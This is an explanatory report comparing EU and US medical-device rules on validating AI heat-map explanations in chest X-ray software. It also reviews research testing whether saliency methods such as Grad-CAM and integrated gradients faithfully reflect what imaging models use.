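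The guidance states that manufacturers may claim a specific clinical benefit for only some of a software product's features, and that "clinical performance is only applicable to those features". A manufacturer who claims that the flag detects pneumothorax, but describes the heat map as supplementary information, therefore does not have to show that the heat map helps anyone.

This rule is sensible for features such as zooming and printing, which do not need clinical studies. A heat map is different because it appears to give a radiologist a reason to believe a diagnosis. The rule sorts features by what the manufacturer claims for them, but the map's influence on the radiologist depends on what she sees.

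A strict notified body has some grounds to object. MDCG also writes that clinical features within the intended purpose "require individual assessment", and a map that appears beside every flag is arguably part of how the manufacturer intends radiologists to use the device. Under the guidance, manufacturers can validate modules separately only if they function independently of each other, and a heat map computed from the network does not. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the map may change even when the accuracy stays the same. MDCG wants manufacturers to consider revalidating clinical performance at each new release, or to record why they did not, but a feature with no claimed benefit had no clinical validation to repeat.

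The MDCG worked example closest to a heat map is a program that outlines organs on CT scans. Its manufacturer claims that it finds aortic aneurysms, fractured vertebrae and liver cysts, and that it matches a radiologist's accuracy. According to the example, a usability assessment is nonetheless sufficient when combined with the literature and the technical tests, and the manufacturer can also analyse existing data where these are available. The example does not call for a reader study. This leniency may be reasonable for an outline of the aorta, because a radiologist can see at once when the line misses the vessel, but she cannot tell by looking at a heat map whether it represents the network accurately.

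### Risk management and usability

Alongside the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer has to list the ways the device could cause harm, estimate the risks and reduce them. A misleading heat map belongs on that list, since it could lead a radiologist to accept a false flag or dismiss a true one. The easiest response is to add a warning to the instructions, but EU device law ranks warnings last, after safer design and protective measures such as alarms.

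The manufacturer may also list the map as a risk control, a measure that reduces the risk from false flags. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective, so the manufacturer would then need evidence that radiologists reject more false flags when they see the map. This requirement is probably the best route in existing device law to a real test of an explanation, but the manufacturer can easily avoid it by naming the radiologist's own reading of the X-ray as the control and leaving the map out of the risk file.

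Usability testing means watching intended users work with the device and recording their mistakes. It could reveal, for example, that radiologists take red on a heat map to mean "certainly diseased" when it only means "contributed more than the blue parts". It would not reveal that the map misrepresents what the model relied on, because the participants have no way of knowing. MDCG's definition of usability includes user satisfaction, but users would probably be satisfied with a plausible map even if it was wrong.

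### What the guidance on the AI Act adds

In June 2025 MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board, its counterpart for the AI Act, jointly published the *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act*, which covers devices that fall under both laws. The FAQ acknowledges that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems" and presents the AI Act as filling that gap.

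The guidance uses stronger language about explanations than the Act does. It calls transparency and explainability "binding obligations" for high-risk devices. Manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI components, including by providing interpretation tools and user interfaces that make the output "meaningful and trustworthy". Articles 13 and 14 of the Act mention such tools only as an example or where applicable. The two groups cannot add duties to the Act, and they note that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of it. A notified body could still quote the guidance if it wanted to insist on an explanation feature.

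The MDCG guidance is less helpful for deciding whether an explanation feature is any good. MDCG writes that the AI Act introduces a requirement to validate high-risk devices "in terms of transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". It also writes that manufacturers must provide evidence for their claims, and that the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law, must verify transparency. This supports reading Article 14 as requiring providers to show that overseers can actually do what the article lists. But MDCG says the regulations leave the choice of method flexible. None of its answers on transparency, oversight or clinical evaluation addresses whether an explanation reflects what the model used, and none provides a measure, a study design or a pass mark.

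For the flag, the same document cites the Act's requirement to test against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. In principle, that requirement could also apply to the heat map. A provider could commit, for example, to a minimum drop in the score after erasing the highlighted region. But transparency has no measure as settled as sensitivity and specificity, which have been standard for diagnostic tests for decades, so the provider would have to invent one. It could then choose a measure it expected to pass, such as the share of radiologists who find the map helpful.

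MDCG's answers on human oversight are mostly about the power to intervene. The system must respond to its operator and must not be able to override its built-in limits. MDCG discusses whether a stop button can count as oversight, and warns against letting a surgeon interrupt a highly autonomous robot when stopping would endanger the patient. These questions matter for surgical robots but hardly arise for software that flags X-rays.

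Notified bodies do not read the technical documentation of every device before it goes on sale. In class IIa, the lowest class for software that supports diagnosis, they examine the documentation for a sample of devices from each category. In class IIb, they examine it for at least one representative device from each generic group. MDCG confirms that these sampling rules still apply to AI devices under the AI Act. A manufacturer with several similar products could therefore obtain a certificate without anyone outside the company having read the file on a particular detector's heat map. The effect of a strict requirement for evidence about explanations would thus depend partly on which files the notified body examined, assuming that the AI Act's requirements apply to medical devices at all by the time it reviews them.

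### How a detector gets cleared in the United States

American device law has no counterpart to Articles 13 and 14, so manufacturers do not need a heat map to meet a transparency duty. The remaining question is what the FDA, the US regulator, asks about heat maps that manufacturers choose to include.

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate need not contain AI. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use if, among other things, it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. More novel products have to take longer routes.

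Clearance by comparison can let an untested feature pass from one device to the next. If the predicate already displays a coloured overlay, the maker of a new detector can present its own overlay as a shared feature. The reviewer then has to compare two overlays, possibly neither of them tested for faithfulness. A reviewer could treat an unusual kind of explanation as a new question of safety, but the procedure does not prompt reviewers to scrutinise explanations.

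The main performance tests are standalone tests, which run the software on a set of images without a human, and reader studies, which FDA describes as comparing users' performance with and without the device. FDA writes that reader studies are typically the main evidence for imaging software that helps clinicians make decisions, because they show the benefit "in the hands of the intended user". It expects the manufacturer to fix the protocol and statistical analysis in advance, keep the test data from the developers, hide the correct diagnoses from the readers, and report confidence intervals to show the uncertainty in the estimates.

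Suppose that a dozen radiologists read 300 chest X-rays and find clearly more collapsed lungs when the screen shows the flag and the heat map. This result shows that the two together help, but not whether the map contributes. The map may even have made performance slightly worse by persuading some radiologists to accept flags they would otherwise have rejected, and the average would not reveal this loss if the flag's benefit was larger. FDA describes the comparison as whether the user with the new device does as well as or better than the user alone or with another device. A manufacturer can make that comparison without ever testing the flag without the map.

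Hospitals may turn the heat map off, however. FDA asks manufacturers to list in the device description the visualisations that users can turn on and off, such as heat maps, and to describe how these settings could affect users' decisions. It does not ask for results under both settings there, although that would be a natural place to require them, because a reader study done with the map on does not strictly apply to a hospital that has turned it off.

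### Software that only sorts the queue

Many imaging products check each new scan and alert a clinician if it looks urgent, so that someone reads it sooner. They do not claim to help with diagnosis, and FDA regulates them as triage and notification software. Under the regulation that defines this type of device (21 CFR 892.2080), the software does not mark, highlight or direct users' attention to a particular place in the original image. Because the clinician still reads the scan in the usual way, FDA asks for lighter evidence, mainly standalone accuracy and proof that the triage works, such as a shorter wait for patients who have the condition.

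A pneumothorax detector sold in the US only for triage therefore cannot lay a heat map over the X-ray. To include the map, the manufacturer has to seek authorisation for the product as detection or diagnosis software, for which FDA usually expects a reader study. Under the US rule, marking a location in the image counts as diagnostic information, whatever the manufacturer calls it. The EU guidance is less strict in this respect, because a map labelled supplementary can go without clinical testing.

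Still, the rule keeps untested maps off triage software without requiring anyone to test them. When a product qualifies as detection software, the marks on the image are its output, and the manufacturer has to show that they help radiologists find disease. Marks can help radiologists find disease and still misrepresent why the model gave its score. A radiologist using triage software sees that it has flagged an X-ray but gets no indication of whether the drain caused the flag.

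### The warning about misleading explanations

An appendix to FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices contains the plainest official statement in either jurisdiction on the reliability of explanations. FDA writes that explainability tools and visualisations can be valuable, but "could also significantly mislead users" if manufacturers do not design and validate them well for their users. It therefore says manufacturers should validate them "through appropriate testing".

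The wording limits how much this recommendation adds. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended, not required. The draft does not define "appropriate", and its table of recommended documents does not list the results of such tests. Validation for the target "users" suggests an experiment with radiologists, which could show that they understand the map or perform better with it. A manufacturer could follow the recommendation without experimenting on the model, such as by erasing the highlighted area, because such an experiment does not involve users.

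FDA's draft contains the right ideas for testing explanations but doesn't apply them to explanations. For devices that resemble questionnaires and measure something loosely defined, it suggests evidence of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Faithfulness is very nearly construct validity for a heat map. The draft also notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to small shifts, rotations, changes in light and random noise, and describes how to measure the variability of an output. A manufacturer could use the same method to check whether a heat map's colours change sharply when the image moves by a few pixels.

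FDA acknowledges that it may not be feasible to explain a complex neural network's recommendation completely, and that users may then be unable to check for themselves whether the recommendation is appropriate. It therefore asks for evidence that users can understand the output and apply it in clinical decisions. For complex devices, it suggests a feasibility study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. Such a study could show that a heat map is harmful if the manufacturer included enough cases that the device flagged wrongly. FDA requires a formal report on this kind of testing only for devices with a critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if the user performed it wrongly or not at all. Manufacturers of other devices may choose whether and how to evaluate usability.

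In other passages, FDA treats transparency mainly as communication. The draft defines it as communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design in a way that people can understand and act on. The guiding principles on transparency that FDA published in 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators are similar, and they include the device's logic in the information to communicate only when it is available. Under either text, a detector with clear performance data and no explanation can count as transparent. This resembles the lenient reading of Article 13 and has the advantage of not pushing manufacturers to produce explanations they cannot validate.

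The draft also reports that transparency information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device, and it mentions users' confidence in the output as a benefit of explainability tools. Greater willingness and confidence are benefits only if the device and the explanation are reliable.

The guidance is still a draft. FDA placed it on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal year 2026, but Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. FDA plans to finalise it within the year and to draft separate advice on generative AI. FDA (2026) had already asked for comments on generative AI in an August discussion paper. The final text could define "appropriate testing" or drop the sentence, but it would still be a set of recommendations.

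### When an explanation takes software out of regulation

In one part of American law, an explanation decides whether FDA regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in a version dated 29 January 2026 that replaced one issued three weeks earlier:

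1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a device such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, and not patients, with recommendations that do not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It is intended to enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

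The pneumothorax detector fails the first criterion, and providing an explanation cannot change that. In FDA's examples, a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a diagnostic recommendation can stay outside FDA's focus, but a program that also analyses the image to produce the findings is a device. Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act quickly.

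A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test could use this route. FDA gives roughly this example and says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software. The same program would be a device if it predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

FDA recommends that developers seeking to satisfy the fourth criterion provide a plain-language explanation that includes the general approach (such as statistical modelling or machine learning), the data behind it, and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. FDA adds that professionals find it helpful to understand how the logic was applied to their patient. FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software.

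This works well for many programs. For example, software that matches a patient's record against a published guideline and displays the passage that applies is inherently interpretable. Its explanation is almost certainly faithful because it displays the passage it used, and the doctor can check it in a minute.

A learned model is different, and the guidance explicitly allows for AI techniques. Suppose the heart-risk program uses a complicated model with 60 inputs and shows the doctor the three with the highest SHAP scores for each patient. If the result actually depended on a fourth input instead, she is reviewing the wrong basis, and may accept the recommendation because she agrees with three reasons that did not affect it. The developer has met the criterion if the display is intended to let her review the basis for the recommendation and does so. But a product that is not a device needs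 no submission to FDA before sale, so no reviewer asks for evidence that the displayed reasons are the real ones.

FDA writes that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether they meet the fourth criterion, and that the displayed inputs should not omit material information. If FDA concludes that a product does not qualify, it can treat the product as an unauthorised device. A usability test shows whether doctors understand the reasons on the screen, but it provides little evidence of where those reasons came from. FDA also seems unlikely to discover an unfaithful explanation in a product whose file it has never seen.

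The exemption can be defended because it covers less urgent decisions with familiar inputs, where a doctor can often form her own view whatever the software displays. But it also gives developers an odd incentive. Adding an explanation can save them the cost of FDA review, while testing the explanation saves nothing and might reveal that the product does not qualify.

### What the public records show

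Outsiders who want to know whether a manufacturer tested its heat map have to start with public records, which are limited. FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision for most authorised devices. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in class III, the highest risk class. Most diagnostic imaging software is in a lower class.

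McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The Clinician-AI Interface*, used US records to catalogue what FDA-cleared products for interpreting medical images show to clinicians. They found many triage products, wide variation in the outputs, and often only limited explanation of the AI's predictions. Because they catalogued what the devices display, we cannot tell from their work how many manufacturers had tested the explanations they offered. For the European market, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, looked for published evidence on 100 CE-marked products and found no peer-reviewed study of efficacy for 64 of them. They were counting studies of the products rather than of the explanations, but a company that has published nothing on whether its product works is unlikely to have published a study of its explanations.

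FDA's draft guidance lists what manufacturers of AI devices should disclose in their public summaries: that the device uses AI and how, the type of model and its limitations, the data used for development and validation, the statistical confidence of its predictions, and the plan for updates. The list does not include tests of explanations, so a summary that mentions none is weak evidence that none were done. A manufacturer could have erased image regions, scrambled the model's parameters and run a reader study with the explanation map switched off, but nothing on the list would prompt it to report these tests. Without that report, a hospital comparing two detectors could not tell that manufacturer's map from an untested one.

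The table compares the evidence manufacturers need for an output with the evidence they need for its explanation. All rows except the last apply to a pneumothorax detector.

| Rule or stage | Evidence for the output | Evidence for its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| EU, valid clinical association | Literature linking the output to the disease | None for what the model used. Evidence of a match with the disease if the manufacturer claims to show its location |
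| EU, technical performance | Accuracy and reliability on suitable data | A check that the software draws the map as specified |
| EU, clinical performance | Results for the intended patients and users | None unless the manufacturer claims a clinical benefit for the map |
| EU, risk management and usability | Control of known hazards, tests with users | The same, with proof of effectiveness if the map counts as a risk control |
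| AI Act, as the 2025 joint guidance reads it | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Validation of transparency by a method the provider chooses, with no test of faithfulness specified |
| US, triage software | Standalone accuracy and proof of effective triage | Does not arise, because the software may not mark the image |
| US, detection and diagnosis software | Standalone tests and usually a reader study | No separate study. The map counts as part of the device |
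| US, draft guidance of 2025 | Detailed recommendations on study design and subgroups | "Appropriate testing", recommended but not defined |
| US, exempt decision support (no images) | No FDA review. The developer should describe its validation results | No FDA review. The basis must be open to the professional's review, and usability testing may be necessary |

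## Do heat maps in medical imaging show what the model used?

A manufacturer can usually sell a pneumothorax detector without finding out whether its heat map reflects the model. Researchers have tested the methods that draw these maps, and most of the popular ones have failed at least one test. A failure doesn't always mean that the map misrepresents the model, because some of the tests measure only whether the map highlights the diseased area.

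### How Grad-CAM draws its map

An image network passes an X-ray through a series of layers, and each layer produces a stack of grids called channels. A channel responds to some visual pattern, and the number in each cell records how strongly the network found that pattern in that part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turned the last of these stacks into a heat map. The procedure has four steps:

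1. Calculate, for every cell of every channel, how much the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. This is the gradient.
2. Average the gradients over each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels together, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the resulting grid over the picture.

In symbols, with $y$ for the pneumothorax score, $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$, and $Z$ for the number of cells:

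$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU is the operation that sets negative numbers to zero, and $L$ is the map.

Suppose a network had three channels, which responded to tubes (weight 0.5), lung edges (0.2) and normal lung markings (−0.4). A cell with a chest drain might have the values 4, 1 and 1, which gives 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. A cell with a clear lung edge and no drain might have 0, 4 and 1, which gives 0.4. A cell of healthy lung with the values 0, 0 and 3 gives −1.2, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The map would be brightest over the drain, which is correct for this network. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of channels, and few of them correspond to anything with a name.

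The last step discards all the evidence against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by saying that negative areas probably belong to other categories in the image, such as the dog in a photograph of a dog and a cat. That reasoning makes less sense for a detector with one yes-or-no output. If the network misses a collapsed lung because normal-looking markings outweighed the lung edge, the map leaves out the part of the computation that caused the error.

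Grad-CAM is also very coarse. Many networks shrink an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7, so the map has 49 values for about 50,000 pixels, and each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. If the X-ray is 35 centimetres across, a cell is 5 centimetres wide, which is several times the width of a chest drain and wide enough to contain both the drain and the lung edge. Some older networks end in a 14 by 14 grid, which halves the cell width. The software blends the colours between cells, so the radiologist sees soft contours that look far more precise than the underlying values.

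A good argument for Grad-CAM is that, in some networks, its map exactly describes the last layer's arithmetic, before negative cells are set to zero. The final step in these networks averages each channel over the image, multiplies the averages by fixed weights and adds them up. Selvaraju and colleagues show that the order of these sums can be swapped, so the score is the average of the map's original cells, apart from constants. DenseNet-121, a common choice for chest X-rays, has this structure.

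But the account is exact only for the last layer. Each cell there contains information from far beyond its own 32-pixel square, often from most of the image. A bright cell at the top of the lung means that the network's summary at that position raised the score. The pixels responsible may lie elsewhere, but a reader can't see this because the stretched map colours the tissue at the cell's own position.

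### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

Other methods trace the score back to individual pixels. A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a score that is a weighted sum of two inputs, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient gives the two weights. For a deep network, it describes only how the score responds to small changes to one image. If the score for pneumothorax is already so close to its maximum that a little more lung edge would barely change it, the gradient at the lung edge is close to zero, even though the edge produced the score.

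Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which deals with this by starting from a baseline image $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black one. It fades the real image $x$ in gradually, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline:

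$$E(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,dt$$

Here $S$ is the score and $t$ runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (full image). The values assigned to the pixels add up to the change in the score from the baseline to the full image.

Multiplying by $x - \bar{x}$ can keep a pneumothorax from showing up in the heat map of a chest X-ray. A pneumothorax is trapped air, which looks black on an X-ray. If the baseline is a black image, $x - \bar{x}$ is close to zero wherever the X-ray is dark, so the trapped air gets almost no credit however strongly the network relies on it. A chest drain is bright and doesn't have this problem. A developer can choose a different baseline, such as uniform grey, but then grey tissue gets almost no credit instead.

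Several popular methods are variations on these. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. XRAI builds on integrated gradients and scores whole regions. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each stage as it passes back through the network, which produces crisp and attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop picture by a Grad-CAM map.

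### Scrambling the parameters

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that needs no radiologist. They drew a heat map for a trained network, replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, and drew the map again for the same image. In the main version, they started at the output and randomized one more block of layers at a time until they had replaced everything the network had learned.

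A heat map can depend on the image, the network's architecture and its parameters. Training changes only the parameters, so they contain whatever the network has learned about pneumothorax. A map that doesn't depend on the parameters would look the same for a network that relies on lung edges, one that relies on chest drains and one that has learned nothing. It therefore can't faithfully show what the network used to produce its score.

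In tests on photographs of everyday objects, gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights, but maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. These last two closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart, the drain and quite possibly the edge of a collapsed lung, so a radiologist looking for that edge might find it highlighted.

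With integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers kept track of which pixels raised the score and which lowered it. When they did, the match with the original map vanished almost as soon as they scrambled the model's top layers. When they looked only at the strength of each pixel's effect, the outline of a bird in the photograph stayed visible through many rounds of scrambling. This is probably because the method multiplies the gradients by the image, which leaves the outline in the map whatever the gradients are. The same method can therefore seem to pass or fail depending on whether the software shows if a pixel raised or lowered the score.

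In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A large network can memorise such labels, but it learns nothing that carries over to new images. Theirs reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for a network trained this way. They point out that if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

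Passing the scrambling test proves much less than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing isn't sufficient, because a program that coloured the X-ray at random, using the network's parameters as the random seed, would also pass. Its map would change completely after scrambling.

### Four tests on chest X-rays

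In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the scrambling test and three other tests to eight methods. They trained networks on two public collections of X-rays, 10,675 for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia, in which experts had marked the diseased area.

The localisation test compared each map with the marked area, pixel by pixel. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the map highlights all of the diseased area and little else. A perfect score is 1. On pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a U-Net, a network trained specifically to draw outlines, scored 0.404.

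The comparison with an average outline was more damaging. Arun and colleagues combined all the outlines from the training and validation images into one fixed picture and used it for every patient in the test set. This picture does not depend on the model or the patient's X-ray. It scored 0.142 on pneumothorax. Only XRAI scored significantly higher, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it, and four methods scored significantly lower. On pneumonia, the average box scored 0.465, and again only XRAI scored higher, at 0.519.

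To pass the scrambling test, a method's map from the fully scrambled network had to differ from the original map at least as much as the maps of two different patients usually differ from each other. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI's maps fit the diseased area best, but they failed for both conditions and were among the least dependent on what the network had learned.

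Guided Backprop passed on both collections, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that scrambling barely changed its maps. The pass rule may explain part of this. When a method's maps look much alike for every patient, even a small change can exceed the usual difference between patients and count as a pass. The measure of similarity also matters. Arun and colleagues used structural similarity. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps in the 2018 experiments had stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's, yet Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed overall. Nobody has settled how much change is enough, so a manufacturer that reports a pass should also report the rule it used.

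In the remaining tests, Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and measured how similar the heat maps were, which they called repeatability. They also compared maps from two different kinds of network, which they called reproducibility. On pneumothorax, the outlines from two U-Nets had a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, while repeatability for the heat map methods ranged from 0.176 to 0.643.

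The table gives their verdicts on each method. The first word in each cell is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia.

| Method | Locates disease better than the average outline | Changes enough after scrambling | Stays similar (above 0.5) after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | no / no | no / yes | no / no |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no |
| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no |
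| Smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes |
| Guided Backprop | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes |

Low repeatability is weak evidence that a map is unfaithful. Two networks can reach the same accuracy while one relies more on drains and the other more on lung edges, so faithful maps of the two should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not agree across models, but regard some stability as desirable. Stability is convenient for a hospital because its radiologists would otherwise have to get used to new maps after every update.

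In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) similarly found that no method met all four of their criteria for trustworthiness when applied to automated musculoskeletal diagnoses. But five methods passed their sensitivity test, including integrated gradients and XRAI, the two that had failed the scrambling test on both of Arun's collections. This suggests that a method's results on one kind of image and network are weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

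### Why matching the radiologist's outline is the wrong test of faithfulness

Arun and colleagues point out a limit of their own localisation test, which is that much of a chest tube may lie outside the area that an expert marks as pneumothorax. If a network relied entirely on the tube, a perfect map would highlight only the tube and score close to zero. The average outline, which uses no information from the network, would still score 0.142. Overlap with an outline measures how well a map finds disease, or at most how plausible it looks.

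A low score on this test therefore has at least two possible explanations. The method may have drawn a bad map, or the network may have used something other than the disease. In either case, a manufacturer's claim that its map shows where the disease is would be false. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants localisation train a network to do it.

Radiologists' outlines also differ from one another, so a fair benchmark for heat maps is how closely two groups of radiologists agree. Across ten kinds of finding on public chest X-rays, areas taken from Grad-CAM maps overlapped with two radiologists' outlines about 24% less, on average, than three other radiologists' outlines did. Grad-CAM did worst on small and irregular findings, as expected given its large cells. It matched the two radiologists' outlines better than the other three radiologists did on atelectasis (lung tissue that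 has lost its air) and consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material).

One of the ten findings was the presence of a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. For this finding, the outline comes much closer to testing faithfulness, because a network that detects devices presumably has to use the part of the image that shows them. The network detected devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the hottest point of its Grad-CAM map lay on the device in only about 36% of the images. This is not conclusive, because a network could partly infer a tube from other signs that the patient is very ill. The result is still worrying, because it suggests that a heat map could fail to reveal the drain shortcut.

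Eye specialists look for much smaller signs, such as the tiny haemorrhages of diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the retina. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, criticised the habit of evaluating heat maps only by altering images and measuring the effect on the model, without involving clinicians. They argue that developers need to validate the maps against clinicians before automated systems can succeed. Such validation makes sense for maps meant for clinicians, but it measures only plausibility. Arun and colleagues note that ophthalmologists and optometrists have rated Guided Backprop highly, yet Adebayo and colleagues likened that method's maps to edge detection.

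Changing the model may help more than changing the explanation method. Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022) report in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* that gradient-based maps often fail to highlight the diseased areas of the retina reliably. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image have more interpretable gradients, but their accuracy usually drops significantly, which Boreiko and colleagues call unacceptable for clinical practice.

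### Pulling the map and the prediction apart

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested whether a heat map changes when the network's prediction changes and stays the same when it doesn't. They trained networks to detect five conditions on public chest X-rays, then searched for tiny pixel changes that would reverse the prediction but leave the heat map unchanged.

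They found such changes easily. In one example, the network's probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the X-ray looked the same and the highlighted regions hardly moved. Over the test set, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, so the networks were wrong almost every time. The maps still had an average similarity of at least 0.76 to the originals, so a doctor looking at them would have seen nothing wrong.

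Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse, altering images so that the predictions stayed the same but the heat map moved to a square in the top right corner, where there was nothing to see. All seven methods they tested could be misled in this way, though Grad-CAM's maps moved less completely than the others. For both experiments, they correlated the size of the change in the prediction with the size of the change in the map. A correlation above 0.5 would count as high, but the best method reached 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the second.

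They also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its architecture or parameters. They made the altered images with three networks of their own and fed them to the prototype, which produced its own heat maps. Its AUC fell by 8.6%, a much smaller effect, while the maps stayed very similar (above 0.88).

Two physicians then tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs of original and altered images. The thoracic radiologist with 15 years of experience got 44.8% right, and a colleague with two years got 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience may have helped. But guessing should get about half right, so the scores give little support for that explanation. They fit better with the general conclusion that the changes are very hard to see.

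These figures describe a worst case. Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find image changes that stop the heat map from matching the prediction, and ordinary X-rays are not deliberately altered in this way. Their experiments prove that such a mismatch can occur, but not how often it occurs in a hospital.

Even the worst case can be interpreted in more than one way. A heat map shows where the evidence is, and the evidence can change while its location stays the same. If altered pixels make the network classify a lung edge as normal tissue, the network may still be using that area, and a map that keeps highlighting it may be right about the location. Software also often rescales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, so the map for a probability of 2% can look as vivid as the map for 67%. The second experiment has a similar weakness, because two images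 can get the same prediction for different reasons. Still, a radiologist who takes an unchanged map as a sign that the model is working normally would be wrong in all these cases.

A more direct approach is to hide parts of the image and see whether the prediction depends on the parts that the map highlights. In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues covered a photograph of a dog and a cat one patch at a time and recorded the effect on the model's score. The resulting maps looked very similar to Grad-CAM's. For medical images, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* proposes curves that relate a map's intensity to the model's predictions, and applies them to MRI scans of brain tumours and a COVID-19 collection of chest X-rays.

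Hiding parts of an image can lower the network's score even if the network did not rely on the hidden region. An X-ray with much of its content removed is unlike any image the network was trained on, and that difference alone may change the score.

### Has reliability improved with newer models?

Most of these experiments used network designs from the mid-2010s. The results matter for older devices that hospitals still use, but many developers have moved to transformers, which divide the image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others. Some build on foundation models, large networks that developers train on huge image collections and then adapt to particular tasks.

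*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* adapts DINOv2, a foundation model from Meta, to three-dimensional scans and compares it with a conventional network whose heat maps come from Grad-CAM. A radiologist rated 50 maps from each dataset without knowing which model had produced which map. Of the 150 Grad-CAM maps, 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately located the lesion's core. The paper reports better explanations from the transformer's attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the scan.

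This is encouraging for localisation, but it is not yet evidence of faithfulness. The radiologist judged whether the maps pointed to the lesion, and an attention map can do that even if the model based its output on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about attention in language models also applies here. The comparison also changes both the network and the explanation method, so the improvement could come from a model that finds lesions better.

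*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) offers better evidence on whether heat maps depend on the model, though not from medicine. It describes a transformer designed to make each image patch's contribution easier to follow. When the researchers scrambled the model's parameters, as Adebayo and colleagues had proposed, the maps changed greatly. But this model was built to be interpretable, so the result is not evidence that a heat map would pass the same test if a manufacturer added it to an ordinary transformer afterwards.

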